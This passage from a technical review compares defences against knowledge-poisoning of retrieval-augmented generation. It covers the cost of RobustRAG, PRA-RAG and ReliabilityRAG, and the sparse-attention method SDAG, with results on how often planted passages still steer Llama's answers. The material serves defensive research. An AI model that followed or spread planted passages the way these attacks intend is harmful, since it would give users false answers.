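The stance classifier's times are only about 1.5% and 16% of the language model's median time to write an answer. These figures imply a median of roughly six seconds per answer. On a CPU, the classifier would add about one second to the user's wait.

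For ten passages, RobustRAG makes ten calls that can run in parallel, then one more to produce the final answer. If every call took two seconds, the user would wait about four seconds. Cordon-MAS makes fewer calls but would take six to eight seconds, because each step needs the output of the previous one. RobustRAG's operator still pays for 11 calls, though most are short. The ten separate prompts together contain the same passages as one ordinary prompt, and only the question and instructions repeat.

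Overlapping groups require much more computation if the model has to answer from each one. With N = 10 and k = 3, every passage appears in 36 of the 120 groups, so the model would process each passage 36 times. With N = 20 and k = 5, it would process each one 3,876 times. PRA-RAG avoids this by working with embeddings, but it compares every pair of groups, which takes 7,140 comparisons for 120 groups and about 120 million for 15,504. Sampling 200 groups reduces the number to 19,900.

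Sampling also helps ReliabilityRAG with long lists. For 50 passages, the full method needs 50 separate answers and up to 1,225 comparisons. Shen and colleagues consider its exact search practical only for lists of up to about 20. With 20 sampled groups, the number of calls stays the same however long the list is, but a high-ranked planted passage is more likely to get past the defence.

### Sparse document attention

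In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) propose a way to process passages separately within a single model call. A language model uses a process called attention to build an internal representation of each token from the tokens before it. In an ordinary prompt, the representation of the fifth passage therefore depends on the first four, any of which may be planted.

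Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG) changes the attention mask so that tokens in one passage cannot attend to tokens in another. They can still attend to the instructions at the start of the prompt and to earlier tokens in their own passage. The question and answer come after the passages and can attend to everything before them. With ten passages of equal length, the mask removes about 90% of the token pairs among the passages. This saves time only if the software skips those pairs instead of computing them and discarding the results.

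To check that passages affect one another, Dekel and colleagues had the model answer using only its representation of an honest passage. The correct answer was less likely when the model had processed that passage alongside a planted one using ordinary attention than when it had used SDAG.

They then tested Llama 8B on 1,000 Natural Questions items with PoisonedRAG passages placed directly in the retrieved list. They compared it with RAGDefender, the similarity filter of Kim and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success:

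| Planted passages | Ordinary attention | SDAG | RAGDefender | SDAG and RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 33% / 41% | 37% / 17% | 28% / 33% | 31% / 17% |
| 1 of 10 | 35% / 36% | 37% / 10% | 35% / 18% | 31% / 6% |
| 2 of 5 | 25% / 52% | 23% / 39% | 35% / 19% | 31% / 16% |
| 3 of 10 | 20% / 55% | 20% / 43% | 38% / 20% | 34% / 14% |

SDAG worked best against a single planted passage, which similarity filters often miss. It was much weaker against two or three, probably because the answer still draws on every passage and can follow the version that appears most often. Adding RAGDefender reduced attack success further in most rows, but the combination was less accurate than RAGDefender alone in every row except the first. SDAG also helped a larger model, Llama 70B, reducing attack success from 39% to 18% when one of five passages was planted.

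SDAG removes no passages, so it doesn't affect recall, but it can still lower accuracy. Dekel and colleagues gave three models only the passages needed to answer HotpotQA questions, with no planted passages. SDAG lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% with Llama, from 78% to 75% with Qwen and from 79% to 73% with Mistral, probably because the models were trained with ordinary attention.

Short training on 1,000 questions with the new mask raised accuracy to 92%, 79% and 80%, respectively. Dekel and colleagues conclude that training fully recovers the loss. However, they compared the trained models with untrained ones that used ordinary attention, so Llama's large gain may come mostly from practice on HotpotQA questions. A model with ordinary attention might have improved as much with the same practice.

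SDAG also requires control over the attention mask, which operators have with open-weight models but not with closed models accessed through an API. With a closed model, they can isolate passages only by making separate calls.
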